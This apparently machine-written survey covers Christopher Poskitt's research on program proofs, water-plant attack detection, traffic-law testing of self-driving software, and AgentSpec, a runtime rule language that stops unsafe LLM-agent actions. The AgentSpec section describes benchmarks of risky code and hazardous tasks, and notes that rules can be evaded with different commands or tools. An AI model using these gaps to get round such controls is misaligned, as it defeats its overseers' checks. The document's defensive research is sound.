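# Christopher M. Poskitt on software-engineering methods for safe LLM agents and autonomous systems

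## Poskitt's position and his early work on program proofs and water plants

Christopher M. Poskitt is a computer scientist at Singapore Management University who works on software engineering, computer security and formal methods, the mathematical analysis of programs. Software engineers have long had ways to state what a program must do, to search for inputs that make it fail, and to stop it when it is about to break a rule. Poskitt and his co-authors have applied these methods to water treatment plants, self-driving cars and, since 2025, LLM agents. An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions, such as running code or moving a robot arm, and receives their results.

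Poskitt (2025), in his *Research Statement* of 16 December, describes his interest as "adapting traditional software quality techniques to non-traditional and complex systems", and names autonomous vehicles, critical infrastructure and AI agents. *PROBGUARD*, a joint paper on a monitor that predicts unsafe behaviour, gives his reasons for including agents. In it, Poskitt, his frequent co-author Jun Sun, Wang and Wei (2025) compare the failures of agents to problems programmers already know: bugs, gaps in the specification, and nondeterminism, where the same starting point can lead to different behaviour. The opacity and adaptivity of the underlying models make all of these worse. The four conclude that safety constraints should become "first-class elements of agent software design", as type systems and contracts are in ordinary software. A type system rejects, for example, a program that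 tries to multiply a name by a date, and a contract states what a procedure requires and what it guarantees. The position depends on somebody being able to write down what counts as unsafe, and the four authors assume that experts in each domain will do so.

Poskitt has also written about agents that produce software. In *Bot-Driven Development*, a research agenda with no experiments, Treude and Poskitt (2024) expected human developers to move from writing code to overseeing groups of autonomous coding bots. They asked how people should intervene and who is accountable when a bot's own decision causes a serious bug.

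Poskitt completed his doctorate under Detlef Plump at the University of York in 2014 and spent three years as a postdoctoral researcher with Bertrand Meyer at ETH Zurich. According to his CV, he moved to the Singapore University of Technology and Design in March 2016 and to Singapore Management University in January 2020. He has been Associate Professor of Computer Science (Education) there since July 2023. Some of his research is on how to teach programming. Nearly all his papers are joint work, often with a student as first author.

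A few terms recur throughout this work and can be illustrated with a water tank. A specification is a precise, machine-checkable statement of what a system must or must not do, for example that the water level must always stay between 250 and 1,100 millimetres. A predicate is a yes-or-no test on a single state or action, such as whether the level is at least 250 millimetres. A trace is the recorded sequence of states and actions in one run, so a machine can check the specification by evaluating predicates along the trace. Fuzzing means automatically generating many varied inputs to find ones that make the system fail, here by emptying or flooding the tank. Runtime enforcement means checking the system's actions against the rules while it operates, and stopping or changing any action that would break them.

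### Proving that a program is right, or wrong

Poskitt's doctoral work used proof rather than testing, which covers only the runs that somebody has tried. It dealt with an unusual kind of program called a graph program. A graph is a network of labelled nodes joined by edges, and a graph program changes it by rules of the form "find a piece that looks like this and replace it with that". Such programs can model pointers in a computer's memory or the objects of a larger software system. When several pieces match, the program may choose any of them, so one input can lead to many outputs.

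Poskitt and Plump built proof systems for these programs on the model of Hoare logic, which Tony Hoare introduced in 1969. Its basic statement, the Hoare triple {P} C {Q}, means that if the program C starts in a state satisfying P and terminates, its final state satisfies Q. Their first systems could express only local, "first-order" properties of a graph. In *Verifying Monadic Second-Order Properties of Graph Programs*, Poskitt and Plump (2014) extended the method to properties of the whole graph, such as having no cycles. The extended language can describe sets of nodes as well as single nodes, so it can express, for instance, that the nodes divide into two groups with every edge running between the groups.

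In 2020 Peter O'Hearn, then at Facebook and University College London, published incorrectness logic, which proves that a program has bugs, whereas a Hoare triple proves that it has none. De Vries and Koutavas had studied an equivalent kind of triple in 2011. The motive was partly practical. *Program analysis*, a set of lectures by Bruni and Gori (2024), describes an environment with more than 100,000 code changes a week, in which a checking tool loses credibility if it raises false alarms. An incorrectness triple [P] C [Q] means that every state satisfying Q can be reached by running C from some state satisfying P, so if Q describes an error, that error can happen.

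The two statements are easiest to compare as sets. Write post(C, P) for the set of all states in which C can end after starting in P. Then

- {P} C {Q} holds when post(C, P) ⊆ Q, so Q may be too large;
- [P] C [Q] holds when Q ⊆ post(C, P), so Q may be too small.

Let C be a command that sets x to 0 or 1 at random, and let the precondition be "true", which allows any starting state. The only reachable values are 0 and 1. In Hoare logic one can prove {true} C {x = 0 or x = 1}. One can also prove {true} C {x ≥ 0}, which is true but allows x = 7, a value that never occurs. A Hoare triple alone therefore doesn't guarantee that any particular state in its postcondition will ever occur. In incorrectness logic one can prove [true] C [x = 1], which means that the value 1 can occur. If 1 crashes the next line, this proves there is a bug. The triple [true] C [x ≥ 0] fails because no run ends with x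 = 7. The Hoare triple {true} C {x = 1} fails because some runs end with x = 0.

A correctness proof has to cover every path through a program, though it may approximate the details along each one. An incorrectness proof may drop whole paths as long as it keeps the details of the rest. For example, if [true] C [x = 0 or x = 1] holds, then so does [true] C [x = 1]. Proponents of incorrectness proofs therefore hope that they will scale better to large programs.

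Poskitt (2021), in *Incorrectness Logic for Graph Programs*, adapted O'Hearn's logic to graphs. His main example is a faulty program for colouring a graph, which means giving each node a number so that no two neighbours share one. The program gives some node the colour 0. Then, as long as it can, it picks a coloured node with an uncoloured neighbour and gives the neighbour a number one higher than that node's. On a triangle, the first node gets 0 and the second gets 1. The third node borders both, so it correctly gets 2 if the program counts up from the second node, but gets 1 and clashes with the second if the program counts up from the first.

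To specify this bug, one can prove that every graph with a clash, a node coloured 0 and no colouring left to do is reachable from some graph with at least one node, but that starting graph may already have contained the clash. Poskitt therefore strengthens both conditions: no node has a colour at the start, and the result contains three nodes coloured 0, 1 and 1. The program itself must then have made the error. He proves the logic sound (every derivable triple is true) and relatively complete (every true triple is derivable, given an oracle that settles implications between conditions). As in his early Hoare logics, the conditions are first-order, so they cannot express "there is a cycle with an illegal colouring"; he and Plump published a stronger version in 2023. The 2021 paper is mainly theoretical. Poskitt suggests that the logic could be the basis for symbolic execution tools, which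 would run graph programs on symbols instead of values to explore many inputs at once, but he did not build one.

In Zurich he worked on concurrency, where several parts of a program run at the same time. *A Graph-Based Semantics Workbench for Concurrent Asynchronous Programs* (Corrodi, Heußner and Poskitt, 2016) uses graph rules to compare successive execution models of SCOOP, a concurrent programming language, and reports a discrepancy over deadlock, in which each part waits forever for another. The extended version, *A semantics comparison workbench for a concurrent, asynchronous, distributed programming language* (Corrodi, Heußner and Poskitt, 2017), explains that the older model deadlocks more readily, but that a program that relied on its coarse locking may stop working as intended under the newer one.

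### Learning what a water plant normally does

All these proofs require an exact description of what each step of the program does. In a water plant, such a description exists for the controllers and little else. The Secure Water Treatment testbed, or SWaT, is a scaled-down but working purification plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. It produces up to five gallons of drinking water a minute in six stages, each with its own small industrial computer that reads sensors and controls valves and pumps. The control programs are simple, consisting of large nested conditionals with no loops. The water and the chemistry are harder to describe exactly because nobody has the full equations. Engineers call such a combination of software and physical process a cyber-physical system.

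To detect an intruder, an operator needs to know how the plant should behave. Chen, Poskitt and Sun (2016), in *Towards Learning and Verifying Invariants of Cyber-Physical Systems by Code Mutation*, proposed learning this from data and tried the idea by hand on a small scale. Chen, Poskitt and Sun (2018) presented the full method in *Learning from Mutants*. They wanted to learn an invariant, a condition that holds in every state of the healthy plant, as a classifier that could label live data as normal or abnormal. Learning from normal data alone leaves the border between the two vague, so they also produced abnormal data, using an idea from mutation testing, in which engineers plant small faults in copies of a program to see whether their tests catch them.

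All the experiments used a simulator of SWaT that runs the same control code as the plant and models the flow of water but not the chemistry.

1. Chen and colleagues ran the unaltered simulator for 30 minutes from each of 20 starting states, logging the levels of five tanks every 5 milliseconds. This gave the normal traces.
2. They generated 700 altered copies of the control code, each with one random small change, such as an "and" in place of an "or" or a different constant. Only 91 of the copies compiled, ran and changed the plant's physical behaviour.
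3. They cut the traces into pairs: the tank levels at one moment and the levels 250 milliseconds later. For each pair from an altered copy, they also ran the unaltered simulator from the same levels, and kept the pair as abnormal only if the outcome differed. Without this filter, much normal behaviour would have entered the data under the wrong label.
4. On 70% of some 1.68 million pairs they trained a support vector machine, a standard method that looks for a boundary between two classes. They held back the rest for testing.

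A straight boundary labelled 63% of the held-back pairs correctly, while a curved one (a radial basis function kernel) reached 91.05%. Accuracy also depended on the number of altered copies. It was only 63% with 300 copies, 23 of them effective, and levelled off from about 500 copies.

Chen and colleagues then checked whether the classifier was an invariant. They collected new normal data from five new starting states and tested statistically whether the classifier labelled more than 91.04% of it as normal. It passed each time. They note that a classifier that labels everything normal would also pass, so the test against attacks is the one that matters.

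They tested the classifier on 55 cases. Fifteen came from an existing benchmark of 36 network attacks on SWaT, in which an intruder falsifies sensor readings or commands; the simulator could support only those 15. The classifier detected all 15, though it detected two late because the false readings drifted slowly and at first had no physical effect. The other 40 cases were new random changes to the control code, and the classifier detected 32. The eight it missed had little effect on the tank levels. In total, it detected 47 of the 55 cases, or 85%.

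The 15 network attacks are better evidence than the 40 code changes, because the code changes came from the same generator as the training data. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that random code changes may not represent those a clever attacker would make, that they studied only one simulated system, and that a fixed set of starting states may have left out rare but normal behaviour. For attacks on sensor readings, they also assume that the plant's log still holds the true levels.

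False alarms are another difficulty. The classifier labelled 99.28% of normal pairs correctly, but a plant that logs every 5 milliseconds yields 200 pairs a second, so the remaining 0.72% would mean more than one false label every second. A usable alarm therefore has to wait for abnormal labels to accumulate. In the experiments, an attack normally counted as detected if the classifier labelled more than 85% of the pairs after its start as abnormal. A plant operator would not know when an attack started and would have to choose a window of time instead, and the results do not show how long it should be.

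### Searching for attacks, and training against them

A defence also needs good tests. Like an incorrectness triple, fuzzing shows that a system can reach a bad state, but by experiment rather than proof. Earlier fuzzers for SWaT, some of them by the same group, stopped at the easiest way of reaching each bad state, so a defence could do well against their tests and still miss every other route. In *Finding Causally Different Tests for an Industrial Control System*, Poskitt, Chen and colleagues (2023) made the fuzzer look for different causes. When it finds a sequence of manipulations that pushes a sensor out of its safe range, it replays the sequence with individual manipulations removed and discards those that made no difference. It treats the remaining manipulations as the causes, excludes every test that shares them, and searches again.

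The method found 33 causally different tests for 16 unsafe states, 106% more than the closest earlier fuzzer, which found one for each state. Most of the gain concerned the water tanks, and for seven of the 16 states the new fuzzer also found only one cause. The causal check also made the test suite much smaller. Without it, a minute's search for one unsafe state could return more than 50,000 supposedly different tests, nearly all of them minor variations. Poskitt and colleagues did part of the replaying on a simulator but confirmed the final tests on the physical plant. They caution that the plant is smaller than the real ones it imitates and that other kinds of system may behave differently.

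A fuzzer and a learned monitor can also train each other. *Developing a Strong CPS Defender* (Hu, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) presents Evo-Defender, in which an automated attacker repeatedly searches for varied ways to disturb a system, and a detector learns from the cases it has just got wrong. Updating the detector this way avoids storing all the old data and retraining from scratch. Hu and colleagues tested Evo-Defender on a simulated chemical plant and a real robotic arm that stacks plastic blocks, instead of the water plant. The detector identified 89 of 103 held-out attacks in the chemical plant and 38 of 44 on the arm, about 86% in both. For the arm, that was nearly three times the rate of the best existing method they compared.

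The water plant's manufacturer had set a safe range for each sensor, so people could say what was dangerous. They had no full specification of how the plant moves from one state to the next, so Chen and colleagues learned a model of this from traces. For self-driving cars, written traffic law supplies much more of the specification, and LawBreaker, a 2022 testing tool, starts from those laws. LLM agents are closer to the water plant. In ProbGuard, experts name the unsafe states, and a model learned from traces estimates how likely the agent is to reach one.

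## Traffic laws as tests for self-driving cars, 2022 to 2025

Before LawBreaker, most automatic tests of self-driving software checked whether the car reached its destination without hitting anything. A car could run every red light on its route and still pass if the junctions were clear. In *LawBreaker*, Sun, Poskitt and colleagues (2022) applied a stricter standard by testing Apollo, Baidu's open-source self-driving software, against China's road traffic regulations. Yang Sun, a doctoral student in Singapore, was first author of this paper and of the later papers on REDriver and FixDrive, tools for preventing and repairing traffic violations.

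Traffic laws are written from the driver's viewpoint, whereas earlier test languages described the scene from above. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2023), an overlapping group, present one such language, AVUnit, in *Specification-based Autonomous Driving System Testing*. With AVUnit, a tester places vehicles, pedestrians and weather on a map and states conditions for the run, such as keeping at least one metre from a certain vehicle. They found 19 kinds of issues in Apollo and concluded that it handles complex junctions and lane changes poorly. But to write a traffic-light rule in AVUnit, the tester has to name the individual lights and vehicles on the map. LawBreaker uses AVUnit to set up scenes but writes the conditions with variables from the driver's viewpoint, such as the colour of the light ahead, so the same formula works on any map.

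### A yellow light as a formula

The formulas are in signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for statements about how measured values must behave over time. Article 38 of the Chinese regulations covers traffic lights. In English translation, its yellow-light clause provides that "vehicles that have crossed the stop line can continue to pass". Sun and colleagues turned this into two requirements that must hold throughout the journey:

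- if the light is yellow and the car is at the stop line, its speed must exceed 0.5 km/h within two time steps;
- if the light is yellow and the car is less than 3.5 metres short of the line, its speed must fall below 0.5 km/h within three time steps.

The law contains none of these numbers. Sun and colleagues chose them because a machine can't check a rule without a deadline, and users can set others. The translation also changed the law's meaning, because the first formula requires a car to continue where Article 38 only allows it to. Sun and colleagues treated the green light the same way, so a car that waits too long at a green light with nobody in its way counts as breaking the law. They intended the second formula for cars that have room to stop, but it doesn't account for approach speed, so it also applies to a car doing 50 km/h three metres from the line, which could not stop in time.

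A true-or-false verdict gives a search little guidance, so LawBreaker also computes robustness, a number for how far a trace is from the border between satisfying a formula and violating it. Suppose the rule is that speed must fall below 0.5 within three steps, and the recorded speeds are 9, 6, 3 and 1. The margin at each moment is 0.5 minus the speed, which gives −8.5, −5.5, −2.5 and −0.5. The car needs to succeed only once, so the best margin counts:

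robustness = max(−8.5, −5.5, −2.5, −0.5) = −0.5

The negative sign means the rule was violated, and the small size means the violation was narrow. With a final speed of 0.2, the robustness would have been +0.3. For a rule that must always hold, the robustness is instead the worst margin. "And" takes the smaller of two robustness values, "or" takes the larger, and "not" reverses the sign.

### Searching for different violations

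A car can break the same law in several ways, and each may result from a different fault. LawBreaker's fuzzer therefore works through a list of those ways.

1. It derives target formulas from each law, one for each way of breaking it. If the rule is "in rain or fog, stay below 30 km/h", one target is "at some moment there is rain and the speed is 30 or more", and the other is the same for fog. The testable laws gave 82 targets.
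2. It generates 20 random scenes, varying the car's starting point, the other vehicles, the pedestrians, the obstacles, the weather and the time of day.
3. It runs each scene in the simulator and computes the robustness of every target it has not yet reached. Since a target describes a violation, a high score is now what counts: the −0.5 in the example above becomes +0.5.
4. If a target scores zero or more, the fuzzer saves the scene as a test and crosses the target off. For each remaining target it keeps the scene that came closest.
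5. It breeds new scenes from the closest ones by recombining them and making random changes, and repeats the process for 20 generations.

Sun and colleagues could write 57 of 60 relevant rules as formulas. One of the other three, which requires drivers to obey ferry staff's instructions, was too vague. They could test only 24 in the LGSVL simulator, whose maps lacked features such as railway crossings and arrow lights. Apollo 6.0 violated 14 of the 24, and Apollo 5.0 violated 12 of those 14. These figures count sub-clauses separately, and the 14 belong to eight articles. Of about 5,000 generated tests of each version, 77 caused accidents with 5.0 and 96 with 6.0. Sun and colleagues attribute the difference to a deep-learning model in the newer version, which drove more aggressively. These findings are from 2022 and apply to old versions of Apollo in simulation.

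The 14 violations vary widely in seriousness. In some tests the car rushed a yellow light and crashed. In others it hesitated at the yellow and then crossed on red, or stayed stopped at a green. Article 58 requires fog lights and hazard lights in fog, but Apollo had no interface for controlling them, so that violation was due more to missing equipment than to bad driving.

The fuzzer did slightly better than random testing in every comparison. Over three scenarios and both versions of Apollo, it reached on average between 16 and 25 of the 82 targets per run, while random scenes reached between 15 and 24. The difference was always less than five targets. Most of LawBreaker's value therefore seems to lie in the formulas, which make it possible to detect the violations that a scene produces.

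### Correcting a plan before the car follows it

The next project, *REDriver* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024), applied the same formulas while the car was driving. Poskitt describes this as a move "from detection to prevention". Apollo continually plans a path several seconds ahead, as a list of points, each with a position and speed, and predicts what other vehicles and traffic lights will do. REDriver intercepts this plan before it reaches the module that steers and brakes, and changes it if the plan's robustness is below a chosen threshold.

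In the paper's worked example, the car is 44 metres from a stop line and Apollo predicts a red light in eight seconds. The plan puts the car 8.15 metres short of the line after six seconds and 0.75 metres past it, still moving, after eight. REDriver handles this in three steps.

1. It scores longer and longer portions of the plan. Up to 0, 2, 4 and 6 seconds the robustness is 42, 28.66, 17.17 and 6.15. With a threshold of 10, the plan first becomes too risky at six seconds.
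2. It calculates how much the score would rise if each value at that moment changed slightly. This requires derivatives, which the functions max and min lack at some points, so it uses a smooth approximation: max(x₁, …, xₘ) ≈ (1/a) ln(e^(ax₁) + … + e^(axₘ)), with a = 10. The derivative is 0.5 for the distance to the line and almost zero for speed, so distance is the value to change.
3. It divides the shortfall by the derivative, (10 − 6.15) / 0.5 = 7.7, and moves the planned position at six seconds back by 7.7 metres. The score there rises to 13.85, and the controller receives the corrected plan.

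Sun and colleagues tested REDriver in LGSVL on scenes in which Apollo was known to break the law. For Article 38, they used three junctions and ran each setting 100 times. The table gives the number of runs in which Apollo 7.0 complied.

| Junction | Apollo alone | REDriver, threshold 0.6 | REDriver, threshold 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double-lined | 40 | 98 | 80 |
| Single-direction | 18 | 91 | 35 |
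| T-junction | 45 | 55 | 43 |

The best threshold for each junction gave 99, 96 and 55. The T-junction had heavy traffic, in which Apollo sometimes issued an emergency stop that overrides any plan. Performance falls sharply at a threshold of 1.0 because many lawful plans have a robustness of exactly 1, and REDriver starts to alter those too. At the single-direction junction, it altered 3.6% of plans at a threshold of 0.9 and 42.6% at 1.0. The check took under 2.5 milliseconds on average.

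Apollo's usual fault at the first two junctions was failing to go on a green light, a duty that the formula had added to Article 38. REDriver achieved its large gains there by making the car proceed, and the average journey at the double-lined junction fell from 71 seconds to about 45. These figures don't show that the car crashed less.

REDriver succeeded on seven of the 14 rules that LawBreaker had found Apollo violating. Sun and colleagues attribute its failure on the other seven to missing simulator support. For example, the simulated car did not respond to a command to switch on its fog lights. REDriver also assumes accurate sensor data, relies on Apollo's own predictions, and can check only as far ahead as Apollo's current plan extends. Poskitt and his co-authors later compared REDriver's warning times with those of ProbGuard.

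### Repairing the driving strategy

Correcting one plan does not fix the fault that produced it. To trace such faults, Huijia Sun, Poskitt and colleagues (2024) developed *ACAV*, which cuts recordings of simulated accidents down to the relevant seconds and searches them for wrong predictions and unsafe planning decisions. ACAV identified causal events in 93.64% of 110 recordings. A better test used 1,206 recordings from copies of Apollo with deliberately planted faults, so the correct answers were known. ACAV was correct for 96.44% of accidents caused by prediction errors and 85.73% of those caused by planning errors.

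*μDrive* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) presents a small language in which passengers can set driving preferences. Each rule has a trigger, conditions, actions and an optional end point. For example, a rule can raise the maximum speed by 10 km/h when the car enters a motorway, if there is no rain, fog or snow, and keep it raised until the exit. The rules adjust the settings of Apollo's planner, while Apollo still does the steering.

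In *FixDrive*, Sun, Poskitt and colleagues (2025) had a language model write such rules as repairs. FixDrive uses robustness to find two moments in the record of a failed drive: the violation and an earlier near miss, when the robustness score first fell to 15 or below. It sends GPT-4 Turbo a picture of each moment from Apollo's display, along with the text of the broken rule, the weather and the planner's default settings. A fixed output format ensures the reply is a valid μDrive program. FixDrive then replays the scene with the new rule in force. The model doesn't run while the car is driving, so its slowness doesn't matter and a person can read the repair before using it.

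In one failure, the car turned right without yielding to a vehicle going straight. REDriver could not prevent the crash because Apollo had predicted that the other vehicle would not be in the way. One of FixDrive's repairs made the planner keep larger following, yielding and overtaking distances whenever a vehicle ahead was closer than 10 metres, so the repair did not depend on that prediction.

Sun and colleagues tested FixDrive with Apollo 9.0 on eight scenes in which Apollo regularly failed. They generated 20 repairs for each scene, of which 15% to 100% worked, depending on the scene. The repair they selected for each scene then passed every run, while Apollo alone passed at most 20%. REDriver passed every run in two scenes and none in four. When the model received a text description instead of pictures, no repair worked in three of the scenes.

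The $0.08 in the paper's title is the price of one query to the model. Where only 15% of repairs work, a working one still costs only about 50 cents on average. It also takes up to 15 minutes of analysis, plus simulator runs to identify it. A more serious concern is that Sun and colleagues chose their near-miss threshold, 15, using the same eight scenes they tested it on. It was the only one of seven thresholds that produced a working repair in all eight.

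Repairs are also meant to help beyond the incidents that prompted them, so the team applied the 22 different repairs from the eight scenes to 269 standard scenarios supplied with Apollo. Completed journeys rose from 244 to 253, and accidents fell from nine to eight. This is good evidence that the repairs do little harm in ordinary driving, but weak evidence that they prevent similar violations elsewhere, since Apollo already handled most of these scenarios. AgentSpec, the group's rule language for LLM agents, later reused FixDrive's rules.

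### From the simulator to the road

Sun and colleagues acknowledge that some of the violations LawBreaker found may come from delays between the simulator and Apollo. They reran each case at least three times, which removes chance events but not a consistent simulator fault. They also gave Apollo the true positions of everything around it, as Baidu recommended while Apollo's perception software was still under development. The tests therefore cover the car's decisions but not failures to see a pedestrian or a sign.

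Other researchers have since found that *EVITA*-style testing still works on Apollo in simulation. *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a generator whose scenes exposed traffic-light, stop-sign and speeding violations. But developers have confirmed few of the failures found in simulation. Researchers using *TARGET*, which turns traffic rules into tests with a language model, recorded 610 violations, collisions and timeouts across seven driving systems, and developers confirmed two as genuine issues. The rest may also be genuine, but nobody has shown how many would occur in a real car.

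*Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (2026) provides the closest evidence from real roads. It covers a Chinese competition among 20 self-driving systems, in which real cars drove on real roads while software fed them virtual traffic. The 15 scenarios were designed to provoke violations. More than half of the systems failed to yield properly to emergency vehicles, to pedestrians on crossings or to oncoming traffic at junctions without lights, so such software breaks traffic laws outside simulators too. China's Article 52, which covers priority at junctions without lights, is one of the laws for which LawBreaker had found no violation in Apollo. The results don't conflict, because the systems and scenes were different, but a fuzzer's failure to find a violation doesn't prove that a system always obeys the law.

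## AgentSpec: safety rules enforced while an LLM agent runs

An LLM agent that runs programs, pays bills or moves objects around a kitchen has no equivalent of the traffic code that supplies a self-driving car's rules. Two organisations using the same agent may also disagree about which actions are too risky. One may let it delete files on a test machine, while the other wants a person to approve every deletion. Poskitt, Jun Sun and Haoyu Wang, a doctoral student at Singapore Management University, released AgentSpec in March 2025. It lets whoever deploys an agent write these limits as short rules, which ordinary software enforces while the agent runs.

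In the version of *AgentSpec* presented at the International Conference on Software Engineering, Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2026) contrast these rules with safeguards that rely on a model's judgement, such as a second model that reviews the agent's behaviour. They consider those safeguards weak in robustness, interpretability and adaptability. An auditor can read a written rule, and its owner can change it without retraining anything.

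### Trigger, check, enforce

AgentSpec is a domain-specific language, a small formal language made for one purpose. Its rules have almost the same shape as those of μDrive, the group's language for driving preferences. A rule for an agent that handles money might read, in plain English:

- trigger: the agent is about to transfer money;
- check: the recipient is not a family member;
- enforce: ask the user.

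Suppose the agent plans to pay an electricity bill. Because the trigger matches and the recipient is not on the list of family members, AgentSpec holds the payment until the user approves or refuses it. A transfer to the user's sister goes through without interruption. Someone has to supply the list and the short Python function that checks recipients against it.

Formally, a rule is a triple (η, P, E), where η is the triggering event, P is a set of predicates and E is a sequence of responses. Each predicate receives the user's request and the agent's trajectory so far. The agent violates the rule when η occurs and every predicate in P is true. The predicates therefore describe unsafe conditions rather than permitted behaviour. Because all of them must be true, adding one makes the rule apply less often.

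There are three kinds of triggering event: the agent is about to act, the state of its surroundings has changed, or it is about to finish. Most rules for programming and household agents use the first kind. Driving rules depend more on changes of state, such as the start of rain. When an agent violates a rule, AgentSpec can respond in four ways:

- it ends the task;
- it asks the user whether to proceed;
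- it runs an action that the rule's author chose in advance, such as switching on the hazard lights;
- it informs the model of the violation and has it plan a different action towards the same request.

Ending the task rules out the dangerous action. The last response is weaker because it relies on the model that produced the bad plan to produce a better one.

Wang and his co-authors built AgentSpec on LangChain, a widely used framework for LLM applications. A LangChain agent works in a loop: it plans an action, carries it out, observes the result and plans again. AgentSpec intercepts the function that runs each turn of this loop, without changing the agent's own code. It checks its rules before an action, after the action returns a result, and when the agent finishes. The researchers expect the approach to work in other frameworks with comparable points to intercept, such as Microsoft's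 AutoGen.

One rule from their tests shows how much depends on the predicates:

```
rule @stop_pouring_damage
trigger
  pour
check
  !is_into_wettable_object
enforce
  stop
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". The predicate lists things that may safely get wet, such as houseplants. If a user tells a household robot to fill a mug and pour the water onto a laptop, the robot can fill the mug and carry it to the laptop, but AgentSpec stops it at the pouring step. ProbGuard, the group's later tool, tries to intervene earlier. The list is cautious because AgentSpec blocks pouring onto anything the rule's author forgot to include.

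Predicates for programming agents are harder to write. In the tests, these predicates checked the text of the program that the agent was about to run. For example, one rule prompts the user to inspect any program that both contacts a website outside an approved list and outputs what it finds. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that tracking data through the program would be more accurate, but consider the simpler check a sufficient first safeguard. The simpler check can miss a program that gets the same result with different commands. The triggers name particular tools, so a rule for one payment tool does nothing when the agent uses another.

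### How many unsafe actions the rules stopped

The largest test used RedCode-Exec, a benchmark of 750 risky instructions for programming agents, with 30 cases for each of 25 risk types. Wang and his co-authors wrote a rule for each type, gave the agent the instructions and recorded what it tried to run. When a rule fired, they acted as the user and let the program run only if they judged it harmless. In 328 cases the agent never tried to run any code, so AgentSpec had nothing to stop. The other 422 cases divide as follows.

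| Outcome | Programs |
|---|---|
| No rule fired | 89 |
| A rule fired, and the reviewers judged the program harmless | 58 |
| A rule fired, and the reviewers blocked the program | 275 |

The paper's headline result is that AgentSpec prevented unsafe executions in "over 90%" of cases. Rules fired on 333 of the 422 programs, or 79%. But in two categories, with 58 programs between them, the agent never wrote the flaw that the instruction asked for, so there was nothing to detect. Excluding those programs gives 333 of 364, or 91%, which is probably the source of the claim. However, rules also fired on another 58 programs that were harmless, so they prevented nothing there. Excluding these too gives 275 of 306, just under 90%. "About nine in ten" is therefore fair, provided the remaining 31 programs, on which no rule fired, were in fact unsafe. Of these, 22 are in one category, side-channel vulnerabilities,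 where code leaks a secret through something like its running time. We can't tell from the counts alone whether the rules missed flawed code there or the agent wrote sound code.

The false alarms are just as concentrated, all falling in four categories: listing sensitive files, writing risky content into files, monitoring the system, and unsafe deserialisation, which means rebuilding stored data in a way that can run hidden code. The reviewers let through every flagged program in those four categories and none in the others. This suggests that four of the rules described the wrong thing, at least for the programs this agent wrote. The test included no ordinary programming tasks, so it doesn't show how often a working programmer would have to answer AgentSpec's questions.

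A more basic limitation is that Wang and his co-authors wrote the rules from the benchmark's descriptions of its risks. The result shows that AgentSpec can express and enforce a rule against a danger that somebody has already described, but it provides little evidence about unforeseen dangers. Wang and colleagues also cite the average of 30 cases per rule as evidence that rules are reusable. But they wrote 25 rules for 25 categories of 30 cases, so the benchmark's design guarantees that ratio.

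The household test had a better design because it included safe tasks. SafeAgentBench pairs hazardous instructions with harmless counterparts, such as pouring water onto a houseplant instead of a laptop. Without AgentSpec, the agent completed between 15% and 79% of the hazardous tasks in nine of the ten hazard categories, and none in the tenth, liquid and spill damage. With 12 hand-written rules, it completed no hazardous tasks. The pouring rule alone dealt with 96 of the 250 hazardous cases. The share of safe tasks completed fell from 58.62% to 54.26%, so the agent lost about one in 13 of the safe tasks it could complete without the rules. That loss seems modest given that such a robot might start a fire. Again, though, the authors knew the hazards when they wrote the rules.

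In the driving test, Apollo, which isn't an LLM agent, complied with the law in every run of eight scenarios in which it had previously failed. The rules came from FixDrive, whose repairs had already passed a similar test. The result therefore shows that rules from another system can remain effective when AgentSpec enforces them, but it isn't new evidence that the rules make driving safer.

AgentSpec checks rules quickly. Loading a rule took 1.42 milliseconds on average. Evaluating the predicates took 2.83 milliseconds in the programming agent's 25.4-second tasks and 1.11 milliseconds in the household agent's 9.82-second tasks. These figures exclude the time a user takes to answer or a model takes to revise its plan, either of which can be far longer than the check.

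### Rules written by a language model

Writing rules by hand takes expertise, so Wang and his co-authors also had a language model write them. They used OpenAI's o1, which they considered the best model available at the time. They gave it a description of the agent and its tools, with three sample rules. For the programming and household agents, they added a tenth of the benchmark cases as examples and tested the rules on the rest. For driving, they gave it only the laws.

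| Agent | Rules written by o1 | Test cases | Risky cases caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 25 | 675 | 87.26% |
| Household | 10 | 225 | 95.56% |
| Driving | 6 | 8 | 62.5% |

This is better evidence of generalisation than the tests of hand-written rules, because o1 had not seen the test cases. However, those cases came from the same benchmarks as the examples, and for the household agent, people first condensed the dataset into ten safety guidelines, which o1 then turned into code. The programming figure is not directly comparable with the "over 90%" for hand-written rules, because it covers 675 test cases, while the earlier figure covers only programs that the agent tried to run.

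Wang and colleagues also describe the household figure inconsistently. The abstract of their published paper gives a "precision" of 95.56% and a "recall" of 70.96%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that really are risky, and recall is the share of risky cases that the rules flag. By these definitions, o1's rules would have missed nearly three in ten hazards. In the results, however, 95.56% is the share of risky cases that the rules stopped, which is recall.

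The second reading fits the numbers better. Stopping 215 of the 225 risky test cases gives 95.56%, while no whole number of cases out of 225 gives 70.96%. If the rules also stopped 88 safe tasks, their precision would be 215 / (215 + 88) = 70.96%. The two labels therefore appear to be swapped in the abstract. If so, o1's rules stopped nearly all the risky cases, but about three in ten of the tasks they stopped were safe.

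Wang and colleagues describe some rules written by o1 that were too broad and others that were too narrow. Given a vague guideline about not pouring liquids where they could do damage, o1 banned pouring altogether, so the robot could no longer water a plant. The code for a rule about heating unsuitable objects failed to detect the danger of a kettle full of wine. In the driving test, one rule made the car stop suddenly for any obstacle within five metres, whereas the hand-written rule adjusted the car's following and overtaking distances. Another applied the 30 km/h limit for fog and rain only in the fast lane. Later models may well write better rules than o1, but a vague guideline can still be misinterpreted. Wang and his co-authors recommend stating the requirements more precisely, which means people must do part of the work.

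### Harm that builds up from permitted steps

Each AgentSpec rule fires at one moment. Its predicates can use the earlier trajectory, but the language has no keywords for order, such as "before" or "until". A rule author who wants the agent to verify a customer's identity before opening an account record has to program that condition by hand.

*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy, 2026) focuses on such procedures and presents a framework that checks whole traces of an agent's tool use. The check can also serve as a training signal. Fine-tuning a model on this signal raised its accuracy by 38 percentage points and its compliance by 17.5 on patterns absent from its training, some of which used new tool names. The model had apparently learned something about the procedure itself, whereas an AgentSpec trigger depends on the tool's name. Training makes compliance more likely but doesn't enforce it, so the two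 methods could work together.

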